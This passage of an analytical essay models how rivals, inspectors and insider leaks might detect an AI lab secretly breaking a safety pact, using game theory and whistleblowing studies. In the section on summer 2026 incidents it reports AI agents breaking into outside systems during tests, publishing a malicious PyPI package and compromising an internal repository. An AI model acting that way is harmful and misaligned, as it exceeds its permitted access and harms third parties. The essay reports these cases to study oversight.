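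Rival labs also need a clear idea of what counts as a violation before they can watch for one. Stigler thought that collusion becomes harder as the best joint policy becomes less clear, and he gave directions of research as an example of a subject where that policy is unclear. Outsiders can monitor a ban on training runs above a certain size more easily than a promise not to let AI systems direct their own research, since a large run at least needs many chips.

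Even governments would struggle to verify an agreement from outside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check on projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. States would have to confirm that declared computing work follows the rules and that nobody is doing undeclared work elsewhere. The paper proposes six main methods, including security features in the chips, devices attached to them, and interviews with staff. It treats satellite images and public information as supplements because they are less robust. A rival lab has little beyond these supplementary sources and its industry contacts.

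Suppliers could provide better evidence. Stigler noted that when governments open sealed bids in public, secret discounts become almost impossible because every competitor can read the prices. Chipmakers and cloud companies could similarly report all large orders to a trusted body, but they might not want to, since they profit from the orders. Stigler quotes a study of steel prices around 1940 in which one very large buyer refused to disclose what it had paid, for fear of betraying its suppliers' confidence. Cloud companies may also be reluctant to betray the confidence of a customer that spends billions with them.

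### Who found the incidents of summer 2026

The 2026 break-ins give some idea of who notices when something goes wrong at a lab, although they were lapses in testing and not breaches of a pact.

| Incident | Who first noticed something | Who tied it to the lab |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, the victim | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 enters the systems of a real company that shares its name with a fictional target | Anthropic | Anthropic |
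| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 publishes a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software | PyPI, whose security systems removed it | Anthropic |
| An internal Anthropic research model enters the systems of a third organization | Anthropic | Anthropic |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. No rival was in a position to see the earlier signs inside OpenAI. In May, its agents had used an internal software repository to communicate in unexpected ways, and in early July they compromised the repository and caused an outage.

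According to Kumari, in *Anthropic says its AI models breached three companies during security tests*, OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led its competitor Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and Anthropic found six in which Claude had broken into real systems. Financial Express' *How Anthropic's Claude AI 'gained unauthorised access' to 3 organisations* (2026) dates the earliest incidents to April, so they went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, identified the incidents the next day and told the three organizations on 27 July.

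Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models, ran the exercises for Anthropic and still missed the problem. Both companies believed that the test machines had no internet access, and according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026), neither knew otherwise until Anthropic's additional monitoring detected it.

The published accounts don't credit a rival or a journalist with discovering any of the four incidents. That doesn't prove rivals are useless as observers, because the incidents that become public are disproportionately those that labs find and choose to disclose. But the pattern is discouraging for a pact. Anthropic searched its records because it wanted to know about its mistakes, whereas a lab that cheats on purpose has a strong reason to delete its records and none to search them. The two signs that outsiders noticed,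 at Hugging Face and PyPI, appeared because the models interfered with other people's systems, which forbidden research in Lab A's own data centre might never do.

The rivals did have one indirect effect, since OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic's search, and Anthropic then urged other AI companies to carry out similar reviews. With more labs, one lab's disclosure is more likely to lead another to look for the same failure. This works well for finding accidents but not deliberate cheating, because a lab that is cheating already knows what such a search would find.

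### When each observer leaves it to the others

Suppose several rivals obtain proof that Lab A is cheating. All of them benefit if somebody reports it, but the lab that does so pays for legal advice, gets into a dispute with Lab A and may lose a supplier. Each would therefore prefer another lab to report it.

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann called this situation the volunteer's dilemma in 1985. *Let George Do It* presents the dilemma as a simple model of an older worry about large groups. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that the larger a group is, the less likely it is to provide even a minimal amount of something that benefits all its members.

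Let m be the number of labs that hold the proof, b the benefit to each of them if anyone reports, and c the cost to a lab that does, with c smaller than b. A lab that reports gets b − c for certain. A lab that stays silent gets b if at least one of the others reports and nothing if none does. Say that every lab reports with the same probability x. In equilibrium x has to make the two choices equally attractive, since otherwise all the labs would switch to the better one:

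$$b-c = b\left[1-(1-x)^{m-1}\right]$$

This simplifies to

$$(1-x)^{m-1}=\frac{c}{b}$$

so each lab stays silent with probability (c/b)^(1/(m−1)). All m of them stay silent with probability

$$\left(\frac{c}{b}\right)^{\frac{m}{m-1}}$$

If reporting costs a fifth of what it brings each lab, the results are as follows.

| Labs with proof (m) | Chance that a given lab reports | Chance that nobody reports |
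|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 11 | 15% | 17% |

A lab that knows it is the only witness always reports, because c is smaller than b. As witnesses are added, each becomes so much less likely to report that the chance of nobody reporting rises, though it never exceeds c/b, which is 20% here.

The calculation also assumes that every lab knows the others have the proof. A lab with private evidence has much less reason to leave reporting to others. Suppose each of eleven rivals has an independent 10% chance of discovering the breach. If one discovers it, there is a 35% chance that none of the other ten did. Since 35% is more than c/b, that lab should report even if it expects every other informed lab to do the same. With these numbers, leaving it to others becomes the better choice only when there are at least seventeen rivals. The volunteer's dilemma is therefore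 a bigger problem for evidence that everybody can see, such as a suspicious jump in public test scores, than for something that one lab learned by chance.

### What people do in experiments

Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, tested these predictions with groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 and 12 people, who played the game 20 times. Everyone received 1 unit if somebody volunteered and 0.2 if nobody did. Volunteering cost 0.2 units, a quarter of the 0.8-unit benefit of having a volunteer. People in larger groups volunteered less often, as the theory predicts, but larger groups were also less likely to have no volunteer, which contradicts it.

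Goeree and colleagues explain this with a model in which people usually pick the better option but sometimes make mistakes. A reanalysis, *Application: Quantal Response Equilibrium and the Volunteer's Dilemma*, fits the same model to their data and gives almost identical volunteering rates. If people decide independently, these rates give the chance that nobody volunteers.

| Group size | Each person volunteers: theory | Each person volunteers: fitted to the data | Nobody volunteers: theory | Nobody volunteers: from the fitted rates |
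|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67% | 6% | 11% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 13% | 13% |
| 6 | 24% | 31% | 19% | 11% |
| 9 | 16% | 24% | 21% | 9% |
| 12 | 12% | 20% | 22% | 7% |

In a group of twelve, people volunteer 20% of the time instead of the predicted 12%, which cuts the chance that nobody volunteers from 22% to 7%.

The result also holds when people play only once and have no opportunity to learn. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, had 648 people make a single choice in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. The benefit was 10 euros, and volunteering cost either 5 or 8. At the lower cost, 31% volunteered in groups of three and 20% in groups of fifteen, with no steady decline after that. Only 67% of the groups of three had a volunteer, and the figure fell to 41% at the higher cost. All twelve groups of fifteen had one, although the theory predicts that about half of them would fail at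 the lower cost and nearly four in five at the higher. (The evidence on the largest sizes is thin, since there was only one group of each size at each cost.)

Studies of people who need help support the same conclusion. Campos-Mercade's *The volunteer's dilemma explains the bystander effect* found that each bystander in a larger group helps later and less often, but the person in need gets help sooner and more often. In *Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?*, each participant gave less money when other potential givers were present, but the recipient received more in total.

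An experiment on whistleblowing shows that extra observers can still do harm. In *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility* (Choo, Grimm and colleagues, 2019), one player divided a pot of money among several others, only some of whom knew its size. These insiders could pay to reveal it. If the pot was small, they had a selfish reason to do so, because outsiders might otherwise reject a fair offer that looked stingy. If it was large, their only reason to pay was concern for the outsiders.

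When only one insider could speak, close to 60% did so, whatever the size of the pot. When a second insider could also speak, the share of insiders who spoke fell to 20% for large pots but did not fall for small ones. The second insider therefore made disclosure less likely for large pots, because two insiders who each speak 20% of the time will inform the outsiders at most 40% of the time, even if they never both speak. For small pots, two insiders who decide independently and each speak 60% of the time would inform the outsiders 84% of the time.

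Whether a rival lab reports a breach may therefore depend on what it stands to gain. A competitor that fears Lab A's secret lead has a selfish reason to expose it, which makes it more like an insider with a small pot. A lab that is far behind, or has plenty of business of its own, may regard the breach as somebody else's problem. Campos-Mercade (2020) reaches a similar conclusion about moral choices in general: a single individual is more likely than a group to produce the good outcome when most people are willing to act, but a group does better when most are unwilling, because it may include someone who is willing.

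These experiments involve individuals playing for small sums, while a lab would consult its lawyers and executives before deciding. Labs could also wait for a rival to report first. In an experiment by Babcock and colleagues that Kopányi-Peuker describes, groups of three had two minutes for one member to make an investment that benefited all of them. Someone invested in about 84% of the groups, but in roughly two-thirds of those groups, nobody did so until the final moments. Labs would have no such deadline for reporting Lab A. If every rival waits two quarters, Lab A gains another 8 units in the running example, even if one of them eventually reports it.

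### Other reasons to keep quiet

A lab with proof of the secret project may be unable to share it without exposing its source, such as a former employee of Lab A or a supplier who broke a confidence. Baker and colleagues see a similar drawback in intelligence gathering by states, because the findings are harder for third parties to verify. A vague accusation protects the source, but other labs can't tell whether the breach is real or the accuser is trying to damage a competitor.

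Reporting also draws attention to the lab that does it. Lab A will probably deny the charge, just as Stigler expected a cartel member caught cutting prices to protest its innocence or blame a disobedient subordinate. Lab A could also demand that inspectors look just as hard at its accuser. A lab with a doubtful project of its own may then decide that reporting would do it more harm than good, and if so it will stay silent whatever the others do. If eight of Lab A's eleven rivals are in this position, only three useful observers remain. Assuming each rival has an independent 10% chance of noticing, the probability that at least one notices and is willing to report falls from 69% to 27%.

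Smaller worries matter too, because they raise c. If c rises from a fifth of the benefit to half, the chance that all five labs with proof stay silent rises from 13% to 42%.

### A shared body that collects reports

Labs could reduce these costs by reporting to a body that keeps the accuser's identity secret. If confidentiality lowers c/b from 0.2 to 0.05, the chance that eleven labs with proof all stay silent drops from 17% to 4%. Several labs could also file a complaint together and split the cost. For a volunteer's dilemma with this kind of sharing, Weesie and Franzen predict that people will volunteer more often than if each bore the full cost, but that larger groups will still do worse. Sharing the cost would therefore not remove the problem.

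A shared body's main advantage is that it can combine clues that are too weak on their own. Suppose Lab A's cheating shifts what each rival observes by one standard deviation, and a rival raises the alarm only when it sees a shift of more than two standard deviations. Each rival then has a 16% chance of catching Lab A. If the body averages the rivals' observations and their errors are independent, the random variation shrinks while the shift caused by cheating stays the same.

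| Rivals observing | Catching Lab A: separate alarms | False alarm: separate alarms | Catching Lab A: pooled observations | False alarm: pooled observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% | 16% | 2% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% | 59% | 2% |
| 11 | 85% | 22% | 91% | 2% |

Pooling information catches Lab A only slightly more often than separate alarms would. Its main benefit is that extra observers no longer bring extra false alarms, so other labs have more reason to believe an accusation. Pooling also has a large effect in Stigler's example of a cartel with ten sellers. A cheat could increase its sales by about 50% without arousing suspicion if its nine rivals kept their information to themselves, but by only about 29% if they pooled it.

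He also saw that pooling becomes more expensive as the number of firms grows, and that the information becomes less reliable because a member of the pool may be cheating too. In a pact among labs, Lab A would belong to the pool, so it could submit misleading data, or find out what its rivals knew and hide the evidence in time. To guard against this, the body would have to employ its own analysts and keep the raw reports away from the members.

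It would also need some protection against false accusations, which rivals have a motive to make. Stigler observed that buyers often invented discounts to see how other sellers would respond. One safeguard is to act only when two labs independently provide evidence. With q at 10%, the chance that at least two of five rivals have evidence is 8%, compared with 41% for at least one. With eleven rivals it is 30%, compared with 69%. Requiring corroboration therefore sharply lowers the chance of detection in a small group, and it makes additional labs more valuable, provided they don't all rely on the same source.

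*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a body of this kind in a draft treaty between states. A coalition led by the United States and China would stop work towards AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The parties would continue to gather their own intelligence, and an information consolidation division would combine their findings. Other evidence would come from chip supply chains, electricity use and whistleblowers. AI labs have nothing comparable, and the planned standards authority's rules on reporting incidents need not include a confidential way to report a competitor.

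The draft treaty also lets a party request a challenge inspection when it suspects a violation. These inspections could solve the problem of evidence that nobody can publish. Lab B might give the shared body a tip that Lab B could never make public, and the body could then send inspectors to find their own evidence. Lab B's source would stay hidden, unless so few people knew about the project that Lab A could work out who had talked.

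The economist Giovanni Maggi showed in a 1999 model of trade agreements why it matters that such a body informs everyone. A country hurt by a violation may be too weak to deter a much larger partner, and other countries cannot help if they don't know what happened. An institution that verifies the violation and informs them makes a joint response possible, which is most valuable where power between pairs of countries is very unequal. A small lab that catches a large one is in the same position as the weaker country. Going public alone might achieve little and make an enemy, so the lab has more reason to report if it expects the body to tell all the other parties. However, those parties may then be tempted to leave the punishment to one another.

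## Leaks from inside the lab that cheats

The people who work on Lab A's secret project can expose it more easily than any rival. They don't have to guess what an unusual chip order means, and they can tie the breach to Lab A straight away. Let w be the number of people who know about the project and λ the chance that any one of them discloses it in a given year. If they act independently, the chance of at least one leak follows the same formula as for rival observers:

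$$1-(1-\lambda)^{w}$$

With λ at 0.1%, the chance of a leak within a year is 39% with 500 insiders and about 5% with 50. The 39% yearly chance is about 12% a quarter, less than half of the 25% a quarter that would deter Lab A in the running example. Leaks alone would deter it only if about 1,150 people knew.

The number of labs isn't in this formula, so it matters only if it changes how many people at Lab A know the secret or how likely each of them is to talk.

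### More labs can mean fewer insiders in each

Lab A's decision to cheat depends on the risk that its own defection leaks. Adding labs may make it more likely that some lab's defection leaks, but that doesn't raise Lab A's own risk. Suppose 6,000 researchers work at the frontier, split equally among six labs. Suppose also that every lab cheats, and that a tenth of each lab's researchers know about its secret project. The number of labs then doubles.

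| | Six labs | Twelve labs, same researchers | Twelve labs, twice as many researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders per lab | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Chance that a given lab's project leaks in a year | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Chance that at least one project leaks in a year | 45% | 45% | 70% |

If the new labs recruit from the existing 6,000 researchers, there are still 600 insiders in total, so a leak at some lab is no more likely than before. But each lab has half as many people who could expose it, which roughly halves its own risk of exposure. If the new labs hire researchers from outside that pool, a leak at some lab becomes much more likely, but Lab A's risk of exposure stays at 10%. Leaks at other labs add to that risk only if a scandal at one lab leads inspectors to search them all.

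Splitting researchers among more labs makes less difference to the chance of a leak if secret research needs a fixed number of people. A project of 50 is as likely to leak from a lab of 1,000 as from a lab of 500, provided that only its members know about it. In a lab of 100, the project would be hard to hide from the other 50 people, who would see half the lab stop talking about their work.

### How often insiders talk

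The rate of 0.1% is only an assumption. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate the real rate from conspiracies that had come to light. He wanted to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the belief that NASA faked the Moon landings. He puts the chance of exposure within t years at

$$1-e^{-t\varphi}, \qquad \varphi = 1-(1-\lambda)^{w}$$

The term φ is the chance of at least one leak in a year, as in the earlier formula, but Grimes uses it as the average number of leaks per year and assumes that leaks happen at random. Since φ can't exceed 1, his formula never gives more than a 63% chance of exposure in the first year, even if a million people know. The distortion is smaller for smaller groups. With λ at 0.1%, his formula gives 500 insiders a 33% chance of exposure in a year instead of 39%, and for 50 insiders the two figures are almost identical.

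Grimes estimated λ from three cases, assuming that each conspiracy had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out.

| Case | People counted | Years until exposure | Minimum yearly leak rate per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the US National Security Agency's surveillance of internet users | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
| The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld treatment from men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
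| Unreliable forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.025% |

Even at the lowest of these rates, a hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965 would have a 95% chance of being exposed in less than four years. But about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% chance of exposure. Grimes concludes that conspiracies probably stay secret because few people know about them rather than because each conspirator is unusually discreet.

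These estimates are encouraging for Lab A. With 500 insiders, the chance of a leak per year is 0.2% at the lowest rate and 12% at the FBI rate, still far below the 39% in the example.

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes used only conspiracies that somebody exposed. Nobody can count the ones that remain secret, so the sample may make people look worse at keeping secrets than they are. Hagen also objects that Grimes made the leak rate per insider too low by counting the National Security Agency's entire staff, although far fewer people could have known about PRISM. Grimes did this to give the conspirators the benefit of the doubt. If only 300 people knew, the rate would be a hundred times higher, at 0.04%. If the FBI case involved only the 28 specialists in hair analysis, the rate would be about 0.44%, and a project with 50 insiders would have a 20% chance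 of leaking each year. At Grimes's lowest rate, the same project has a 0.02% chance. His three cases can't narrow the range much further.

They do suggest whom to count. The philosopher M Dentith pointed out that none of the three people who exposed these conspiracies had taken part in them. Hagen accepts this but adds that all three worked within the institutions involved. For Lab A, w should therefore include anyone who might come across the project, such as the engineers who maintain its computers and the accountants who pay for its electricity. A team of 50 researchers could easily have 200 potential witnesses.

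Grimes also had to correct his formula for groups whose size changes. As Little Atoms pointed out, the original treated a shrinking group as if it had always been its final size. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) adds up the risk over time instead. Suppose Lab A's project has 500 insiders in its first year and 50 in its second, with λ at 0.1%. The original formula gives a 9% chance of exposure over the two years, and the corrected one gives 36%. Lab A can't undo its early risk by shrinking the team, and the 450 people who left the project still know about it.

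Ross, in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, notes that the difficulty of keeping secrets doesn't rule out small conspiracies that never need new members. Hagen cites the philosopher David Coady's point that a conspiracy can succeed even if people eventually find out. Lab A's would succeed if the leak came only after the lab had secured a permanent lead.

### Biopreparat's fifteen years

The Soviet Union kept a much larger programme secret. In 1974, two years after signing a treaty that banned biological weapons, it set up Biopreparat, an apparently civilian agency that developed them. In *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek* (1999), Alibek told the US Congress that he had been the agency's first deputy director, responsible for about 32,000 employees and 40 facilities, just over half of the whole weapons programme. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, puts the total at about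 70,000 people. Some 40,000 of them worked in Biopreparat, including about 9,000 scientists and engineers.

In 1979, an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 68 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, but people in the West cited the outbreak as evidence of a weapons programme. Western governments learned how large the programme was only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior biologists, defected to Britain and revealed that it was ten times larger than Western intelligence had suspected. Alibek confirmed this after defecting to the United States in 1992.

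At Grimes's lowest leak rate, a secret shared by 32,000 people has a 16% chance of lasting fifteen years. If only the 9,000 scientists and engineers knew, the chance would rise to 58%. At the 0.1% rate in Lab A's example, at least one of 9,000 insiders would almost certainly have leaked the secret in the first year.

Biopreparat shows that thousands of insiders don't guarantee early exposure, but it is weak evidence about the leak rate at an AI lab. Soviet scientists risked severe punishment for talking and couldn't simply resign and join a foreign competitor. Many employees may also have believed the civilian cover story.

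The programme remained in dispute even after it was exposed. Russia officially ended it in 1991, but Alibek told RFE/RL (1998) that secret work on offensive weapons continued. Russian officials insisted that their research was purely defensive. Other parties may take a former insider's word seriously but still want documents or an inspection before they punish anyone.

### Channels that grow with the number of labs

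When the leak rate is low, the yearly chance of a leak is roughly λ times w. If doubling the number of labs halves the number of insiders at Lab A, each insider must become twice as likely to leak to keep Lab A's risk the same.

People are more likely to leak when they would lose little and gain a lot by it. Dentith (2022), in *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, describes a conspiracy like this as having high "defectibility", a term from the philosopher Charles Pigden. Dentith adds that defectibility can change over time, for example when a new government would treat an informer more leniently. More rival labs could also raise it, because Lab A's researchers would have more places to go.

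Researchers who leave take their knowledge with them. John Schulman, for example, co-founded OpenAI and worked at Anthropic before joining Thinking Machines. Suppose 5 of Lab A's 50 insiders move to rivals, where each has a 1% chance of disclosing the project in a year, ten times the rate of those who stay. Lab A's yearly risk rises from 5% to 9%, which nearly offsets the effect of halving the number of insiders. The number of former insiders also grows as the project continues.

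However, moving to a rival doesn't always lead to a report. The new employer may prefer to copy the forbidden method or leave the reporting to another lab, and the researcher may fear a lawsuit over trade secrets. Lab A can also give its insiders shares that they forfeit if they resign, which costs much less for 50 people than for 500.

Suppliers and investors also connect labs. A cloud company employee who learns about Lab A's project is one more person who could leak it, and each additional lab is another customer the employee might tell. An investor may sit on one lab's board and own part of another. Google, for example, competes with Anthropic and invests in it. But investors in Lab A lose money if the project becomes public, and suppliers may lose a customer, so both have reason to keep quiet.

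More labs could also make whistleblowing less damaging to a career. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, examined 30 prominent whistleblowers from 15 industries, at least 90% of whom were insiders. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43% to 57%, with the ranges reflecting cases with missing information. If each rival has an independent 20% chance of being willing to hire Lab A's whistleblower, the chance that at least one would is 20% with one rival, 67% with five and 91% with eleven. The odds are lower if labs generally distrust people who leak, or if several have secrets of their own.

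Even willing whistleblowers may be too slow. In Beri and Baker's cases of continuing wrongdoing with a known end date, the wrongdoing lasted a median of three years. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers first reported within a year of discovering the problem, but half of all first reports went to someone inside the organization. At Lab A, an internal report could give managers time to destroy evidence. In the running example, Lab A would also gain 16 units from a year's delay, as much as it loses if caught.

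Beri and Baker's sample includes only successful and mostly famous whistleblowers. It helps explain why people come forward, but it doesn't show how many others knew and stayed silent, so it can't be used to estimate λ.

### Protection and rewards

At least 87% of the whistleblowers in the sample seem to have acted partly for moral reasons, while fear of retaliation was a deterrent in more than 40% of cases. This suggests that protection could persuade some silent insiders to speak. Current laws offer a little of it:

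- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report violations of the law or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. It covers employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.
- The EU's AI Office has run an encrypted online tool since November 2025, through which people can anonymously report suspected breaches of the AI Act.
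- A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would add federal protection in the United States.

These measures are poorly suited to exposing a secret breach of a voluntary pact. Breaking a private promise isn't necessarily illegal, so an engineer who reports it might not qualify for protection. SB 53 may not cover the engineer anyway, since the people doing forbidden research are unlikely to be responsible for managing safety incidents. An internal reporting channel also helps little if the lab's leaders approved the project.

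None of the three measures includes a financial reward. Beri and Baker recommend one modelled on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. According to Scher, that programme has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Financial incentives played a role in 27% of Beri and Baker's cases, even though rewards were rarely available.

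A share of the penalty is worth nothing if there is no penalty, as under the White House accord. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so the same percentages would yield at most $300,000 each time, a weak incentive for a researcher whose shares in Lab A may be worth millions. A pact could avoid the problem by having all parties pay into a reward fund in advance. With more parties, each would have to contribute less.

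Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to be effective and note that both have strong precedents. Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. Scher and Thiergart's optimism seems reasonable for a lab with 500 insiders, but Baker and colleagues' doubts seem more important when the lab uses a hand-picked team of 20.

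A pact could also require more people to vouch for each lab. Scher proposes that at least five employees from different divisions regularly declare that no forbidden research is under way or planned. Employees who don't know about such research could sign in good faith, so the declaration is useful only if they have the access to check. Lab A would then have to deceive or recruit them, since they would be potential witnesses.

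### Fewer people in the room

Automated research could make all of these human channels less useful. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an international agreement takes effect. He points out that AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers. With λ at 0.1%, if five people can direct work that once needed 500, the yearly chance of a leak falls from 39% to 0.5%. Each of the five would need a yearly chance of leaking of nearly 10% to bring the overall chance back to 39%. Lab A can also choose the five people it trusts most, so their leak rate will probably be lower than average.

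When a smaller team makes leaks less likely, outsiders can't always look for a large computing cluster instead. Scher cites an analysis that found developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s (powerful AI chips) for about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Many ideas still need testing at a larger scale, which is easier to detect, but the early work could leave few traces outside the lab.

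Automated research may leave more evidence inside the lab. AI agents can record every experiment and instruction, so one insider could copy proof that would once have required several witnesses. Lab A could keep fewer records, but its researchers would then find it harder to build on earlier results.

The AI systems might also refuse to take part. Scher and Thiergart suggest designing them to follow agreed principles, such as not helping anyone violate an international agreement. They think this is probably feasible for 2024 systems after a few years of work, but could be extremely difficult for more capable ones. Lab A trains its own models, so the other parties would still need to check that it hadn't removed this restriction from the copies it uses in secret.

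## Whether detection improves or worsens as labs are added

Inspectors, rivals and insiders can each expose Lab A, so its defection stays secret only if all of them miss it. Let q be the chance that a given rival both notices the breach and reports it in one quarter, and ℓ the chance that an insider leaks. If each of them succeeds or fails independently of the rest, the chance that somebody catches Lab A is

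$$p(n) = 1-\left(1-\frac{s\,k}{n}\right)(1-q)^{\,n-1}(1-\ell)$$

### Inspectors, rivals and leaks combined

These inputs are assumed, since nobody has measured them for AI labs. Inspectors can examine two labs a quarter and find a breach half the time. Each rival has a 5% chance of noticing and reporting a breach, and leaks add another 5%.

With six labs, the inspectors have a one-in-six chance of catching Lab A, so they miss it 83.3% of the time. All five rivals miss the breach or keep quiet about it 77.4% of the time, and nobody leaks it 95% of the time. Multiplying these three probabilities gives a 61.3% chance that Lab A's breach is not exposed, which makes p about 39%. The last column of the table replaces the independent rivals with a single source that they all depend on and that reveals a breach 5% of the time.

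| Parties | Inspectors alone | Independent rivals alone | Leaks alone | All channels, independent rivals | All channels, one shared source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 10% | 5% | 43% | 40% |
| 6 | 17% | 23% | 5% | 39% | 25% |
| 12 | 8% | 43% | 5% | 50% | 17% |

With independent rivals, detection gets slightly worse and then recovers, because the damage to inspection comes early. Going from three labs to six costs the inspectors about 17 percentage points, while the extra rivals add 13. Going from six to twelve costs the inspectors only 8 points, and the rivals add 20. With these inspection figures, one more lab raises p only if

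$$n^2 > \frac{1}{q}$$

where n is the number of labs before the newcomer joins. At a q of 5%, the low point is five labs, with p at 38%. If q is only 1%, newcomers don't help until the group has more than ten labs, and p goes from 38% with three labs to 25% with six and 22% with twelve.

If all the rivals share one source, a new lab adds nothing to detection but still spreads the inspectors more thinly, so the probability of detection, p, can only fall. It would level off at just under 10%, the probability of detection from the source and the leaks alone.

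In the running example, cheating gains Lab A 4 units and getting caught costs it 16, so the chance of getting caught, p, must be above 25% to deter it. If rivals detect cheating independently, p stays above 25% with three, six or twelve labs. If they rely on a shared source, p is high enough with three labs but falls just short with six, at 24.8%. With twelve, Lab A would comply only if the loss from getting caught rose to more than 23 units.

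The recovery at twelve labs depends on each rival being as willing to report as it was with six. In the volunteering experiments by Goeree and colleagues, the fitted rate of volunteering fell by about a third between groups of six and groups of twelve. A similar fall would lower q from 5% to 3.2%. With twelve labs, p would then be 39%, no higher than with six. The fall may be smaller if rivals obtain their evidence privately, because they have less reason to wait for each other to report.

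Inspection capacity matters more than the leak rate. If the leak rate halves each time the number of labs doubles, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, p is 46%, then 39%, then 49%. If inspectors could examine two-thirds of the labs however many there were, p would rise from 43% to 51% to 64% as labs were added with independent rivals, and would stay at 40% with a shared source. All of these figures are probably too high, because a lab that can fool inspectors is likely to be good at fooling its rivals too.

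### One alarm for the whole group

The analysis so far assumes that honest labs never break the agreement. Real labs might break it by accident, just as OpenAI and Anthropic unintentionally broke into outside systems in 2026. In *Repeated Games with Many Players*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) make such accidents central to a general theory of how much information a group needs to cooperate.

Player-level noise refers to accidents that can make what a player does differ from what it intended. Each player's accidents are independent of the others', and the evidence that everyone sees depends only on what the players did.

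Suppose an alarm sounds at the end of any quarter in which at least one lab broke the agreement, without showing which. If accidents never happen, this one bit of information is enough for a group of any size. The alarm stays silent when everyone complies, so Lab A knows that cheating is certain to set it off. If the labs respond by abandoning the agreement, Lab A loses as much with a thousand partners as with two, provided that the agreement's value to each lab doesn't depend on the number of labs.

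Now suppose that each lab that tries to comply has a 10% chance of an accidental breach in any quarter. (Sugaya and Wolitzky also allow accidents in the other direction, where a lab that means to cheat ends up complying. Leaving those out simplifies the arithmetic.)

| Parties | Chance of an alarm when every lab tries to comply | Chance of an alarm when Lab A cheats | Difference that Lab A makes |
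|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 100% | 73 points |
| 6 | 47% | 100% | 53 points |
| 12 | 72% | 100% | 28 points |
| 50 | 99.5% | 100% | 0.5 points |

In a group of fifty, somebody has an accident almost every quarter, so Lab A's cheating rarely changes what anyone sees. Watching the alarm for several quarters doesn't solve the problem in a large enough group, because Lab A's effect on any fixed number of alarms shrinks towards zero as the group grows, and Lab A cares little about alarms in the distant future.

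### How much information each lab needs

Sugaya and Wolitzky measure the information available to a group with channel capacity, C, a concept from information theory. C is the most that one period's evidence can reduce uncertainty about what each player did. A single alarm has a capacity of at most one bit, while a separate, reliable yes or no for each of twelve labs can provide twelve bits. Dividing C by the number of labs, n, gives the information available per lab.

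Their main result limits how much temptation the labs can resist. In any equilibrium, meaning any set of strategies from which no lab would gain by departing alone, the gains that labs give up by not cheating average at most

$$\varepsilon=\bar u\,\frac{\sqrt{2}\,(1-2\pi)}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac{C}{n}}$$

Here ū is the gap between a lab's best and worst payoff in one period, π is the smallest probability of any outcome under the noise, and C is measured in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). The discount rate, 1 − δ, measures impatience. When it is much larger than C/n, ε is close to zero and the labs behave almost as if they would never interact again. With δ fixed, the information needed grows in proportion to the number of labs.

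The proof combines two limits. Lab A has a reason to comply only if its conduct affects the evidence and the evidence affects its future. Because accidents are independent, learning about Lab A reveals nothing about Lab B, so the information about all n labs can't add up to more than C. On average, then, the evidence can respond to any one lab only weakly when C/n is small. The limit on how strongly the future can reward or punish comes from a companion paper, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*:

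$$\text{gain from cheating} \le \sqrt{\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\times\text{detectability}\times\text{payoff variance}}$$

Detectability measures how much cheating changes the odds of each possible signal, and payoff variance measures how much a lab's payoff varies in equilibrium. Higher detectability can make up for lower payoff variance. If the evidence is nearly perfect, the threat of a penalty can deter cheating even though honest labs are almost never penalized and their payoffs hardly vary.

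These limits apply no matter who holds the evidence, even if one trusted mediator sees all of it and privately tells each lab what to do. Sharing information through a joint body may therefore help labs use what they have, but it can't provide information that nobody collected.

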